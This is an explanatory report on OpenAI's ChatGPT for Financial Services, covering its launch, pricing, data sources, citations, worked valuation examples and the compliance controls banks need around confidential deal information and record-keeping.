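# ChatGPT for Financial Services, OpenAI's product for bankers and research analysts

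## What OpenAI launched, and the work it is aimed at

ChatGPT for Financial Services is a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms. OpenAI launched it on 10 September 2026. The product combines financial data on OpenAI's servers with links to data services that banks already pay for. Its AI model, GPT-6 Astra, can turn this material into research notes, spreadsheets and slide presentations. OpenAI began with investment banking, in which banks advise companies on acquisitions and raising money, and equity research, in which analysts study listed companies and publish opinions on their shares.

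### The launch and the terms of access

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes the product as "a tailored ChatGPT Work experience", referring to the company's workplace version of ChatGPT. But according to Forlini's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026), Nick Turley, OpenAI's vice-president and head of ChatGPT, told reporters it was a distinct offering that takes many of its features from ChatGPT Work and adapts them for finance. The distinction matters mainly for access, because a bank that already has ChatGPT Work must still ask OpenAI for the product.

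OpenAI designed the product with Morgan Stanley, one of the largest American banks, and Evercore, a smaller firm that specialises in advising on deals. Turley spent much of his time in New York during development, and his team settled the main features with staff of the two firms. According to OpenAI, those staff had the most trouble getting reliable data and producing high-quality documents, which influenced where it chose to start. The partners' work is also meant to guide later post-training (further training of a model after its first, general training) and the product's expansion into other parts of finance. Morgan Stanley's warm statement in the announcement gives no figures on use or results, and the bank is unlikely to be impartial because it helped design the product.

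Individuals cannot subscribe. Both Forlini and Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI targets Wall Street bankers with a new version of ChatGPT*, reported that a bank first needs an enterprise account, which OpenAI sells to whole organisations, and then has to apply to OpenAI for clearance. OpenAI reserves the product for "eligible financial institutions" but did not define "eligible" in the announcement. Its general page for the finance industry had no criteria in late November either, so a hedge fund or a small advisory firm has to ask OpenAI whether it qualifies.

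OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* lists ChatGPT for Financial Services among the agreements billed in US dollars per token, a token being a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Any fee per user depends on the individual agreement. In late November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. Cached input, which is text that the system has recently processed and can reuse, cost $1 per million. At those prices, a task in which the model reads 2 million new tokens, reuses 3 million and writes 200,000 would cost $33 ($20 plus $3 plus $10), before extras such as web searches or the faster mode, which doubles the rate. Users can also set the model to put more effort into a task, which raises the bill because it uses more tokens at the same price per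 token. A given bank may pay different rates, since OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* refers to "contracted rates".

At the September launch, OpenAI promised to add newer models to the product as they came out. By late November, its price list for ChatGPT Work included a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million tokens read, $0.40 cached and $40 written. The invented task would cost $25.20 on that model. The list has no separate line for ChatGPT for Financial Services, so it does not show which of the two models a bank's staff now use by default.

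In late November, OpenAI still described the product as a tool for financial research, editable financial models and pitchbooks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have no entry under the product's name between 9 September and 26 October, but they record changes to the ChatGPT tools around it, including an add-in for Microsoft Word on 17 September.

### An acquisition pitch, from request to deck

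Much of the product's purpose makes sense only to readers who know how a junior banker spends the week. The following example is invented, and its figures are rounder than real ones.

On a Monday evening, a managing director, the senior banker who looks after a group of clients, sends a short email asking for a pitchbook. This is a slide presentation in which a bank proposes a deal, or its own services, to a client. She is meeting the chief executive of Alder, a maker of industrial machinery, on Thursday and wants to suggest that Alder buy Birch, a listed pump manufacturer. Nobody has hired the bank yet. A vice-president and then an associate pass the request down to an analyst, the most junior rank in investment banking, who is usually a year or two out of university.

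The analyst starts by gathering filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to a regulator. Birch's annual report shows sales of $500 million and EBITDA of $90 million. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which bankers use as a rough measure of what a business earns from its operations. According to a note deep in the report, Birch spent $10 million that year on closing a factory. If the analyst judges that this cost will not recur, he adds it back to get an adjusted EBITDA of $100 million. Finding the note and deciding whether the cost was unusual takes much longer than the addition, and every valuation that follows depends on that decision. OpenAI illustrates the product with this step, in which a banker inspects the notes behind an adjusted EBITDA to see which costs the company left out.

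The analyst next compares Birch with similar companies, an exercise bankers call "comps". He picks perhaps eight listed makers of pumps and valves and divides each one's enterprise value (the market value of its shares plus debt minus cash) by its adjusted EBITDA. Suppose most of the results fall between 9 and 11. At those multiples, Birch's adjusted EBITDA of $100 million would make the whole business worth between $900 million and $1.1 billion. Birch has shares worth $800 million and net debt of $100 million, so it trades at 9 times, the bottom of the range. The managing director can therefore argue that Birch looks cheap, but that argument depends on the choice of the eight companies, and two competent analysts might choose differently.

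A discounted cash flow analysis (DCF) leaves the stock market aside. It values a business as the sum of the cash it will generate in future, with each year's cash marked down because money later is worth less than money now. If C₁ to C₅ are the cash flows that the analyst forecasts for the next five years, r is the yearly discount rate and g is the rate at which cash grows for ever after, then

value = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + … + C₅/(1+r)⁵ + [C₅(1+g)/(r−g)]/(1+r)⁵.

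If Birch's cash flow is $60 million next year, then grows by 5% a year until the fifth year and by 3% a year after that, the formula gives a value of about $1.07 billion at a discount rate of 9%. Roughly three quarters of that value comes from the last term, which covers the years beyond the forecast. Raising the discount rate to 10% lowers the value to about $915 million. Reasonable people can differ by a percentage point on the rate, so bankers show a grid of results for several rates, and reviewers check the assumptions first.

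A rival bidder might be a private equity fund, so the analyst also runs a leveraged buyout (LBO) analysis. In a leveraged buyout, a fund buys a company largely with borrowed money, uses the company's cash to pay down the loans, and sells it some years later. Suppose a fund buys Birch for $1 billion, half of it borrowed. After five years, adjusted EBITDA has reached $130 million, and the fund sells Birch for 10 times that, or $1.3 billion. It repays the remaining $300 million of debt and keeps $1 billion, double the $500 million it put in, for a return of about 15% a year. A fund that requires 20% could put in only about $400 million of its own money, so with the same loans it could pay about $900 million. The market already values Birch at that amount, so a fund that requires 20% could not outbid Alder.

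Alder could offer Birch's shareholders $960 million, 20% above the current share price. Including debt, the deal would value Birch at $1.06 billion, which is inside the range from the comparison, just below the higher DCF figure and well above what the fund could afford. The analyst puts the numbers into slides that profile Birch, make the case for combining the companies, chart the valuation ranges side by side, and show how Alder might pay. The slides follow the bank's template, including its fonts, footnotes and bar colours.

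The review that follows often takes up more of the night than the analysis. The associate finds that one of the eight comparable companies sold a division in the spring, so its multiple is out of date. The vice-president wants a discount rate of 9.5%. The managing director cuts six slides and asks for two new ones. Each change has to be carried through the spreadsheet and every slide that shows an affected number, and a figure that differs between page 4 and page 11 can embarrass the bank in front of the client. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported that investment banking analysts often spend more than 80 hours a week at their desks while a deal is live. Repeated requests to tweak slides are so common that "pls fix" has become a Wall Street joke.

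OpenAI's example of using the product covers most of this sequence. In the passage Forlini quotes, a team compares an acquisition target with its peers, tests how revenue growth affects the valuation, and turns the result into an editable financial model or a pitchbook in the firm's template. The example does not cover the managing director's idea that Alder should buy Birch, her relationship with the chief executive, or the reviewers' judgement.

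### How equity research differs

In equity research, the word "analyst" also includes senior people, who may have followed the same fifteen or twenty companies for a decade. Analysts write for investors, mainly fund managers. For each company, they maintain a financial model, forecast sales and profit, set a target price for the shares and recommend that clients buy, hold or sell.

Research analysts use much of the same material as bankers, including filings, transcripts of earnings calls, comparisons between companies, and discounted cash flows. But a pitch is a one-off due by a client meeting, whereas research follows the dates on which companies report results. When Birch reports its quarter at seven in the morning, the analyst has to put the new figures into the spreadsheet, see where they differ from the forecast, work out why, and send clients a note before or soon after the market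 opens. Several of the companies an analyst covers may report on the same day. For this work, speed and consistency from one quarter to the next matter more than how a slide looks.

A mistake in a research note also reaches more people than one in a pitchbook, which goes to a single boardroom after three layers of review. The note goes out under the analyst's name to many investors at once, and some of them trade on it within minutes. Research analysts work from public information and must form their own opinions, so banks keep them apart from colleagues who advise companies on confidential deals. A product that serves both groups therefore has to draw on the same public data for each while keeping their private files separate.

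### From Project Mercury to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's interest in this work became public almost a year before the launch. On 21 October 2025, Bloomberg (El Chmouri) reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, in an effort code-named Project Mercury. The bankers had worked at firms including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, KKR, Morgan Stanley and Evercore. Some students from the business programmes at Harvard and MIT also took part.

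Recruitment involved hardly any human contact. Applicants had an interview of about twenty minutes with a chatbot, then took tests on financial statements and building financial models. Those who passed were expected to deliver one spreadsheet a week for transactions such as stock market listings and the restructuring of struggling companies. A reviewer sent back comments, and the contractor fixed the faults. The formatting had to follow industry conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the examples to be acceptable to a bank as well as arithmetically correct.

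El Chmouri wrote that the finished work went into "OpenAI's systems". An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company uses outside experts, recruited and paid by third parties, to improve and evaluate its models in various fields. Former employees of both firms that later became design partners took part, but each firm has so many alumni, thousands between them, that this isn't evidence of a link. OpenAI did not mention Mercury when it launched the product, and it is still unknown whether the contractors' spreadsheets helped train GPT-6 Astra.

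In December 2025 OpenAI published *ChatGPT for financial services* (2025), a kit of ready-made prompts and guides for financial firms. It was one of the first finance offerings that customers could use, but it was only teaching material for people who already had ChatGPT. It is easy to confuse with the later product of the same name.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released more substantial tools, including a trial version of ChatGPT for Excel, an add-in that builds and edits spreadsheets from plain-language instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), the add-in links its answers to the cells it used and asks permission before changing a workbook. The same day, the company connected ChatGPT to the services of Moody's, Dow Jones Factiva, MSCI and other data companies. It warned that users might still have to work on complex formulas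 by hand and tidy the formatting, which is a real limitation for people whose superiors send back slides over small formatting errors.

The March release ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI said it had worked with industry practitioners to improve the model on finance tasks, again without naming Mercury. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on OpenAI's internal investment banking test, up from 43.7% for GPT-5. The test includes building a linked forecast of a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. OpenAI wrote and marked the test, so the scores are better evidence of progress between its models than of how a bank would rate the work. On 5 May, the Excel tool became available on all ChatGPT plans, along with a version for Google Sheets, both running on GPT-5.5.

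GPT-6 Astra arrived in early September. By September 9, according to OpenAI, users of ChatGPT's voice mode could use it for harder questions, and on September 10 it launched as the model behind the new product. Compared with March, banks got a stronger model, data that needs no separate contract, and their own templates in one package. Access is more limited, however. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could soon install the Excel add-in, while the September product is available only to institutions that OpenAI approves.

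### What OpenAI wants from it

Turley told reporters that finance is one of three industries for which OpenAI has chosen to build specific products, along with cybersecurity and software engineering. He hopes this one will be "the one product" large banks ever need, and called it the "canonical product" that OpenAI wants the industry to adopt. Forlini describes the launch as part of a wider effort by AI companies to earn more from businesses by packaging their models for particular industries. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, had offered a version of its Claude assistant for financial analysis since mid-2025.

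In its written announcement, OpenAI is more cautious than its head of ChatGPT. It calls the product "one way we serve customers across the industry", says that finance will need a range of solutions, and invites banks and software firms to build their own applications on its models. The two statements differ partly because they refer to different times. The product's first version serves two groups, which make up a small part of the workforce at a bank with tens of thousands of employees across branches, trading floors, lending departments and back offices.

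Joseph Kim, who leads the product, told reporters that his team is looking for new ways for both groups to work, as well as faster ways to do what they already do. His example was a dashboard, written by ChatGPT, on which a banker could change an assumption and see the projection change without adjusting cells in Excel. For the Birch pitch, that would let the vice-president try a discount rate of 9.5% herself instead of sending the spreadsheet back to the analyst.

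## How the product finds data, cites it and builds documents

The vice-president can't try a new discount rate on Birch until the product has Birch's figures, and how it gets them affects how easily she can check them. Forlini described the screen as the familiar ChatGPT window with a few new switches for bringing in financial data. A request can draw on three kinds of source.

| Route | Examples | Who holds the data | Who pays the data company |
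|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in data | Daloopa, PitchBook, LSEG News, Crunchbase | OpenAI, on its own servers | OpenAI, which includes the data in the product |
| Existing subscriptions, through shared sign-in | S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, Dow Jones Factiva, Moody's | The data company | The bank, under the contract it already has |
| Connectors | More than 50, including S&P Global, FactSet, Datasite and Box | The data company, or the firm that stores the bank's files | The bank |

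Some companies supply data by more than one route. A bank can reach PitchBook's data through OpenAI's copy or PitchBook's own connector. LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) supplies news through OpenAI's copy and the rest of its data through the other routes.

### Built-in data

Built-in data is financial data that OpenAI licenses, indexes and hosts, so a bank doesn't need to negotiate a separate contract or connect anything. It includes financial statements, earnings call transcripts and information on private companies. Daloopa supplies figures from listed companies' filings. PitchBook (the data company, not the slide decks called pitchbooks) covers private companies and the funds that invest in them. Crunchbase tracks private companies' funding, investors and acquisitions.

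The main risk is that OpenAI's copy is incomplete or out of date. If Birch publishes its results at seven in the morning and the copy changes at noon, a research analyst who asks at eight will get last quarter's numbers. In OpenAI's announcement, Crunchbase's chief executive, Jager McConnell, described its data as "continuously updated and verified", but the announcement does not give a refresh schedule for the hosted copies or their coverage. Daloopa advertises more than 6,000 listed shares worldwide for its own ChatGPT connector, which leaves out many small companies, and the hosted version may not match it.

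### Existing subscriptions and shared sign-in

Large banks already pay for several of the services in the second row. Their contracts give each user entitlements, or rights to see particular data sets, which the data company must check before it releases anything. OpenAI plans for the data company to recognise a banker from her ChatGPT sign-in, look up what her firm has paid for, and automatically give her access to that data.

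The plan addresses the problem that a banker's existing login for a data provider may not work inside ChatGPT. In a February listing for its ChatGPT app, S&P Global (2026) warned customers that access to the app was separate from their Capital IQ credentials and told them to contact their account team. By contrast, the connector that LSEG introduced in December 2025 worked for anyone with LSEG credentials, according to PYMNTS's *LSEG Brings Market Data Into ChatGPT*.

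At launch, OpenAI said it was still working on shared sign-in with all five companies. Its release notes from 9 September to 26 October do not list a working link with any of them. They list a related change on 16 October, when administrators gained a page for controlling "Sign in with ChatGPT", a general function that lets people use their ChatGPT identity in outside applications. Shared sign-in with a data company would need something like it, but the entry names no data company. In late November, OpenAI's finance page did not mention the links. A data company could have switched one on without OpenAI listing it, so a bank needs confirmation from each supplier before relying on shared sign-in.

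Users may be unable to get data through ChatGPT even when the link to the supplier works. A banker's licence may let her read a data set on the supplier's own screen but not pull it into an AI system. A user may also get no data if her ChatGPT account and her data account have different email addresses.

### Connectors

A connector lets ChatGPT read from or write to another company's software or database. The finance connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The data company runs a server that offers named operations, each with a description of the inputs it needs. One might return a company's yearly sales, given the company's identifier and the year. The AI model reads the descriptions, picks an operation and fills in the inputs. The server checks the user's permissions and sends back the result, which the model uses in its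 answer.

S&P Global uses a server of this kind, built by its AI unit Kensho, to give customers their licensed financial data and earnings call transcripts. Other connectors give access to a bank's own material, such as files stored in Box and documents in Datasite, which runs the online document rooms where buyers inspect a company during a deal.

To use PitchBook data in ChatGPT, a firm needs a PitchBook licence and single sign-on credentials (one company login for many services), according to PitchBook's *Help* page. An administrator has to enable the connector, and each user then has to connect an account. New PitchBook data sets stay off in ChatGPT until the administrator ticks a box, so a bank's staff might assume that ChatGPT is searching the PitchBook research reports the bank pays for when it isn't.

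Each step of a request can also go wrong. The model may choose the wrong operation, confuse two companies with similar names, or ask for the calendar year when the company's financial year ends in June. The server may be slow or return an error. A plausible figure for the wrong year is harder to notice than an error message. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that connectors for financial data "can be challenging" to use well. It tuned the most popular ones, including those of S&P Global and FactSet, through automated evaluation and iteration. This generally means running many test requests, finding the failures, changing the set-up and rerunning the tests. The announcement gives no failure rates from before or after this work.

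Forlini reported that banks can also connect their Bloomberg subscriptions. The text of OpenAI's announcement mentions FactSet but not Bloomberg, so a bank that relies on Bloomberg terminals should ask which Bloomberg data ChatGPT can read.

### Why hosted data allows finer citations

OpenAI gives citations as one reason for hosting data itself. Its announcement did not describe its index, but systems of this kind generally split each filing into small pieces, such as a paragraph or a table, and store each piece with a record of its document, page and position. When a banker asks about Birch's factory closure, such a system searches the pieces and passes the best matches to the model with their records, so the model can attach the right record to each figure it writes. In OpenAI's product, the banker can follow a figure to a specific table or passage and see the supporting information highlighted.

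With a connector, ChatGPT receives only what the other company's server sends, which might be a number with or without a link, so it cannot highlight a row in a table that the server didn't send. Source links are available both through connectors and for data that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI lists Daloopa's connector as supplying figures with "direct source links" and PitchBook's as supplying "associated source metadata", which is information about where each item came from. When OpenAI hosts the data, it can cite evidence more precisely and control how it appears on screen. That saves time for an associate who would otherwise follow a link to a 200-page annual report and look for the table.

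OpenAI also says hosting gives "higher accuracy", but it has not published a comparison. Data from Daloopa and PitchBook is available both hosted and through connectors. Daloopa (2025) announced its ChatGPT connector nine months before OpenAI built the company's data into the product. A tester could fairly easily compare the two methods by putting the same few hundred questions to the hosted copy and the connector, then counting the mistakes.

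### What a citation proves

A correct citation means that the source contains the figure, but the figure may still be the wrong one to use. If ChatGPT gives a company's sales as $500 million and cites an annual report, the number may be in the report but cover the previous year or only one division. The company may also have corrected it in a later filing.

When the model calculates a figure from cited numbers, such as a ratio, no source contains the result, so a reviewer has to check both the inputs and the calculation. Citations also help only if someone opens them, and a slide with a source beside every figure looks the same whether or not the associate has checked the links.

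Adjusted EBITDA, the example OpenAI chose for the product, is a good test because it depends so much on judgement. Companies that publish the figure usually provide a reconciliation, a table that starts from a standard profit figure and lists each item management added or removed. Suppose Cedar, an invented maker of hospital beds, reports EBITDA of $80 million after spending $12 million on restructuring and $8 million on litigation. Its management calls both costs unusual and adds them back. Similar companies trade at nine times adjusted EBITDA.

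| Step | Management's version | If litigation recurs every year | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported EBITDA | $80m | $80m | Open the citation |
| Add back restructuring | $12m | $12m | Open the citation for the amount; judge whether the cost is unusual |
| Add back litigation | $8m | Nothing | Open the citation for the amount; judge whether the cost is unusual |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $100m | $92m | Redo the sum |
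| Value at nine times | $900m | $828m | Redo the multiplication; judge whether nine is the right multiple |

The product would take the same figures from Cedar's filing in both versions, and every citation would be correct. The $72 million difference in value comes entirely from the decision about litigation. The effect is proportionally larger for shareholders because lenders are paid first. If Cedar has net debt of $300 million, the value of its shares falls by 12%, from $600 million to $528 million.

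Earlier filings would help with the decision. Suppose they show that Cedar had litigation costs of $7 million, $9 million and $6 million in the three previous years, and that management called them unusual every time. ChatGPT could collect those figures too, and an associate could confirm each one from its citation. Someone still has to decide whether four years of lawsuits make legal bills an ordinary expense for Cedar. A cautious banker might treat the four-year average of $7.5 million as a normal cost, which gives an adjusted EBITDA of $92.5 million and a value of $832.5 million. Another might add back the full $8 million after finding that all the cases came from one faulty product and that Cedar has settled the last of them.

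If the analyst calculated the multiple of nine from other companies' EBITDA before litigation costs, he cannot fairly apply it to a figure for Cedar that deducts them. Deducting the other companies' litigation costs too would lower their EBITDA, raise the multiple somewhat and narrow the gap between the two values.

In OpenAI's example, the banker makes this decision. OpenAI says the product can trace figures across periods and interpret annotations in public data, and it would need both abilities to point out a cost that recurs every year. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether the product would do this without being asked. This matters because an analyst may ask only for Cedar's adjusted EBITDA, receive $100 million with an accurate citation, and move on without noticing the recurring cost.

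### Spreadsheets, slides and dashboards

The product can turn a team's figures into PowerPoint presentations, Excel spreadsheets, Word documents and simple web dashboards. A bank's administrators can use a dedicated page to publish templates for the three Microsoft formats to the teams that use them. An advisory team might get a template for the standard company profile, and a research team might get one for its notes. Kim, the product's lead, told reporters that a new intern would have "all of this pre-loaded and ready to go" on the first day.

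Templates should spare junior bankers some of the formatting corrections that take up their evenings. But they only control how a document looks, so valuations on different pages can still be inconsistent.

When an assumption in a spreadsheet changes, the results update only if their cells contain formulas rather than typed numbers. If the cell for Cedar's value multiplies adjusted EBITDA by nine, it changes from $900 million to $828 million when the vice-president removes the litigation item. If the cell contains only the number 900, it stays the same, and the mistake may reach the client. OpenAI promises "editable" financial models, but a model with typed numbers is also editable. A reviewer can check for formulas by changing one assumption and seeing which cells update.

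Bankers can then revise the files in Excel, PowerPoint and Word using ChatGPT add-ins. The Word add-in, released in September, can draft from notes, rewrite selected passages and adjust headings from a panel beside the document. In September, OpenAI also added a version of deep research, a function for longer investigations, to ChatGPT Work. Users can redirect it while it is running and ask for the result as a document, presentation or spreadsheet. The add-ins and deep research are general ChatGPT tools that a bank can use alongside the product.

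The product also makes interactive charts that give access to the underlying data and sources. OpenAI's sample is a "value bridge" for a leveraged buyout, which breaks a fund's profit into its causes. In the Birch example, the fund put in $500 million and ended with $1 billion. Adjusted EBITDA grew by $30 million, which added $300 million at an unchanged multiple of ten, and repaying debt added the other $200 million. Growth accounts for three-fifths of the gain, so a banker can ask whether it is realistic.

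On launch day, OpenAI also released a Data plugin for ChatGPT Work that builds interactive dashboards from a company's connected data and can use a team's own definitions of its measures. Dashboards make it quick to try out assumptions, but they are less familiar to banks than spreadsheets and harder to review. An associate can click on a cell in Excel to read its formula, whereas a dashboard's calculations are in code that ChatGPT wrote, which many bankers cannot read. Bankers can still compare the dashboard's results with a spreadsheet for a few sets of assumptions, and would be wise to do so before showing its numbers to a client.

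### Effort, time and cost

Users choose low, medium or high effort for each task. OpenAI told reporters that the higher levels, which cost more, could produce better work, but did not say how much better.

The cost is easier to estimate. The invented task in the previous section cost $33 at GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, with 2 million new tokens read, 3 million reused and 200,000 written. Suppose that at high effort the model rereads its material more often and does more working, so that it reuses 6 million tokens and writes 600,000. The bill rises to $56, made up of $20 for new tokens, $6 for reused tokens and $30 for written tokens. Most of the increase comes from the writing, because each written token costs five times as much as a new one and fifty times as much as a reused one.

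An extra $23 is easy to justify if it prevents a mistake on a deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but harder to justify for a question such as what Birch's sales were last year, especially when thousands of employees ask several like it every day. To control spending, administrators can set monthly limits for users and groups, give a workspace a budget and receive alerts. But an analyst who is close to a strict limit may choose low effort for work that needs more.

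OpenAI showed reporters a few sample slides that it said GPT-6 Astra had made in about ten minutes. Forlini thought this could be faster than making a presentation from scratch. She did not report how many slides there were, which effort setting OpenAI used, or whether anyone had corrected them. The ten minutes also exclude the banker's time, including any spent checking the slides. If an analyst needs three hours to make a set of slides and half an hour to check it, the product saves over two hours when its slides take an hour to check, but only about 20 minutes when they take three hours. Turley told the same reporters that "there's a difference between what looks good in a demo" and output that people can use.

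### Training later models on the data

Besides giving its models access to the built-in data sets, OpenAI promised in the announcement to post-train them to find, interpret and use the data as the best analysts do. It gave no method or date.

One common approach would be to give a model thousands of questions with known answers, let it search the data, and adjust it so that searches that lead to correct answers become more likely. The model might learn that PitchBook's valuation of a private company dates from its last funding round, or that a company's latest filing may correct last year's figures. A model that has learned where to look for Cedar's EBITDA, instead of memorising it, can still find the figure when it changes next year.

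The approach works best where a question has one right answer. A grader can mark a retrieved figure as correct or incorrect, but experienced bankers may disagree about Cedar's litigation costs. A model trained on one bank's view could then repeat it to every other customer. OpenAI could use several experts or train the model to present the different views, and its work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore may provide some of the expert judgement needed.

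OpenAI's promise covers the data it hosts. S&P Global, whose data customers reach through a connector, says that its app works without exposing its data sets for training. If post-training succeeds, the product may become better at using data from Daloopa or PitchBook than data from their competitors, so bankers may come to prefer the built-in sources even where their firm pays for another. OpenAI does not train on the banks' own business data by default.

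### What OpenAI's launch documents leave out

The announcement, the finance page from late November and the release notes up to 26 October contain no error rate for the finished product. A bank would want to know how often a cited passage does not support the figure, how often the figure belongs to the wrong period or company, and how often the product gives an answer when it should have reported that the data is missing. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "state of the art" at finding information, financial reasoning and producing files, but that describes the model, and a banker's results also depend on the index, the connectors and the templates.

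These documents also do not explain how the product chooses between sources that disagree. Suppose Daloopa shows Cedar's adjusted EBITDA as $100 million, following the company's own table, while another data company applies a standard definition to every company it covers and gets $92 million. The product could cite either figure correctly. But if it takes Cedar's figure from Daloopa and the comparable companies' figures from the other data company, the valuation will mix two definitions even though every citation is correct.

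OpenAI's help centre has separate articles on the product's data sources and setup, and an approved bank can ask OpenAI directly about anything they don't cover. The bank can also test the product on its own past work. A team could take fifty finished deals whose figures it has already agreed on, ask for the same figures by each route, and count how many come back wrong and how many of the wrong ones have a citation that looks convincing.

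## Confidential information, record-keeping and supervision

A bank takes little risk when it tests the product on finished deals, because most of the figures are already public. If word gets out during a live deal that one company wants to buy another, the target's share price will probably jump, the buyer may have to pay more, and anyone who bought shares on the news may have broken the law. The bank also has to keep records and supervise its staff, whether they write a slide themselves or ask ChatGPT for it.

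In the United States, these duties fall mainly on broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. Large banking groups usually employ their investment bankers and research analysts through a broker-dealer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, regulate broker-dealers. Neither certifies AI products, so a firm that buys OpenAI's controls still has to show that it uses them properly.

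### The controls

OpenAI built the product on the security functions of ChatGPT Enterprise. Each control leaves the bank with something to do.

| Control | What it does | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Staff log in with their company account | Protect those accounts |
| Automatic account management | ChatGPT accounts open and close as people join or leave the bank's staff directory | Keep the directory current, including when people change teams |
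| Access by role | Administrators choose which groups can use which connectors and skills (saved instructions for a task) | Define the roles and check who holds them |
| Separate workspaces | One group's chats, files and settings stay apart from another's | Decide who belongs in each, and what both can reach |
| Retention settings | Administrators choose how long ChatGPT keeps material | Match the periods to the law |
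| Exportable logs | Records of activity go to the bank's own archive | Check that they are complete, store them and review them |
| Read and write switches | Administrators allow or block a connector's access to other systems, and its power to change them | Choose a setting for each connector |
| No training by default | OpenAI does not train its models on the bank's business data unless that default changes | Keep staff from pasting the same data into personal accounts |

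OpenAI also encrypts the data in storage and in transit. This protects files if someone intercepts them, but it doesn't stop an employee whose account has too much access from opening them. The announcement limits two of the controls to "supported" logs and "supported" actions, so a bank needs a current list of which logs and actions are supported.

Employees who use personal AI accounts for work create the same record-keeping problem as those who use private messaging apps. US regulators have fined many banks because staff discussed business on messaging apps that the firm did not record. The law firm Debevoise, in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), advises firms to consider offering an approved AI tool, partly so that employees have less reason to use an unapproved one. A bank can use Workspace Blocking in ChatGPT Enterprise to restrict its users to the workspaces it allows,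 but this can't stop an analyst from photographing a screen and using a personal account on a phone at home.

### Inside information

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a broker-dealer to establish, maintain and enforce written procedures to prevent the misuse of material non-public information, meaning undisclosed information that would matter to investors, such as Alder's plan to bid. The procedures must be reasonable for the firm's type of business. A firm can breach this duty even if nobody trades on a leak, because the duty concerns the procedures.

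Banks rely on information barriers, the rules and technical controls that keep one part of the firm from seeing another's confidential material. OpenAI says a bank can enforce them by creating several workspaces. The bank has to decide where the barriers run, approve anyone who crosses one, and watch for trading in the shares of companies involved in its deals. It should also check its confidentiality agreements with clients before uploading their files, since the agreements may restrict which outside companies can hold the files.

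### Two teams and one target

Suppose Birch's board puts the company up for sale. One team at the bank advises Alder, and another advises Elm, a private equity fund. Many banks would decline one of these clients, but this one has both clients' consent and has promised to keep the teams apart.

Alder is ready to pay $1.06 billion, including debt. Elm would accept a return of about 17% a year, so with $500 million of loans it could pay up to $960 million. If Alder's team learned of that limit, Alder could offer $970 million instead. If Birch's board accepted, Alder would save $90 million at the expense of Birch's shareholders.

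The bank gives each team its own workspace. When an analyst on the Alder team asks ChatGPT for earlier valuations of Birch, it should find nothing from the Elm team's chats and uploads, because those are in a workspace he can't enter. If the teams shared one workspace, this protection would depend on the sharing settings of every project and file.

But both workspaces connect to the bank's document storage. If the connector signs in as each user, it returns only files that user can already open. If an administrator instead set it up with one account that can read every deal folder, ChatGPT can retrieve Elm's valuation for Alder's analyst and cite it accurately. Separate workspaces don't prevent this, because the leak happens in the storage system behind them.

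Individual sign-in does not help when the permissions are wrong. Suppose an associate on Elm's team saved the fund's bid in a folder that the whole mergers department can open. For years such mistakes did little harm, because colleagues had to know the folder existed. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to complete a task in many steps, may search every folder it can reach and find the bid when an analyst asks for "everything we have on Birch". A bank therefore has good reason to correct old permissions before turning on a storage connector.

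Confidential information can also leak through less obvious systems. OpenAI's list of connectors includes Intapp, whose software advisory firms use to track deals and check for conflicts of interest. Alder's team could learn from a list of live assignments that the bank also works for Elm, even if the list contains no valuations. An agent with write access could save a draft in a shared folder. The exported logs contain both teams' questions, so they are confidential too, and only compliance staff who work outside both teams should be able to search them.

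The bank can check the arrangement before the teams start work. A compliance officer puts a dummy document containing an invented phrase in Elm's folder, then uses an account on Alder's team to ask ChatGPT for the phrase. She repeats the test for each connector and whenever someone changes the permissions. The test detects a badly configured account, but not a banker who passes confidential information directly to someone on the other team.

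Separate workspaces also take work to run. A bank that gave each of 200 live deals its own workspace would have to manage members, templates and connector settings for all 200. A more practical plan might have one workspace for research, another for most banking teams, and extra ones for deals with unusual conflicts. Confidentiality within the main banking workspace would then depend on roles and file permissions, which are easier to get wrong than separate workspaces.

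### Keeping records

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, with the first two in an easily accessible place. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from rewriting or erasing a record, or keep a time-stamped trail of changes from which the firm can recreate the original.

The SEC wrote its record-keeping rule for paper and later applied it to email. How the rule applies to a banker's question to ChatGPT is less clear, because no second person is in the conversation. But the law firm Covington, in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* (2025), points out that AI output may count as correspondence or another communication that a member firm must review and keep. The cautious course is to keep both the questions and the answers and let lawyers classify them later.

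OpenAI's logs give the bank much of the data it needs for its records. SecurityWeek reported that they cover time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, memories (details that ChatGPT stores about a user) and lists of users, and that they feed outside archiving services. In *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI announced additional logs of administrators' actions and sign-ins, which would show who widened a permission and when. Each exported file covers a set period and, according to OpenAI, cannot be altered. Once the files reach the bank, its own archive has to meet the SEC's standard.

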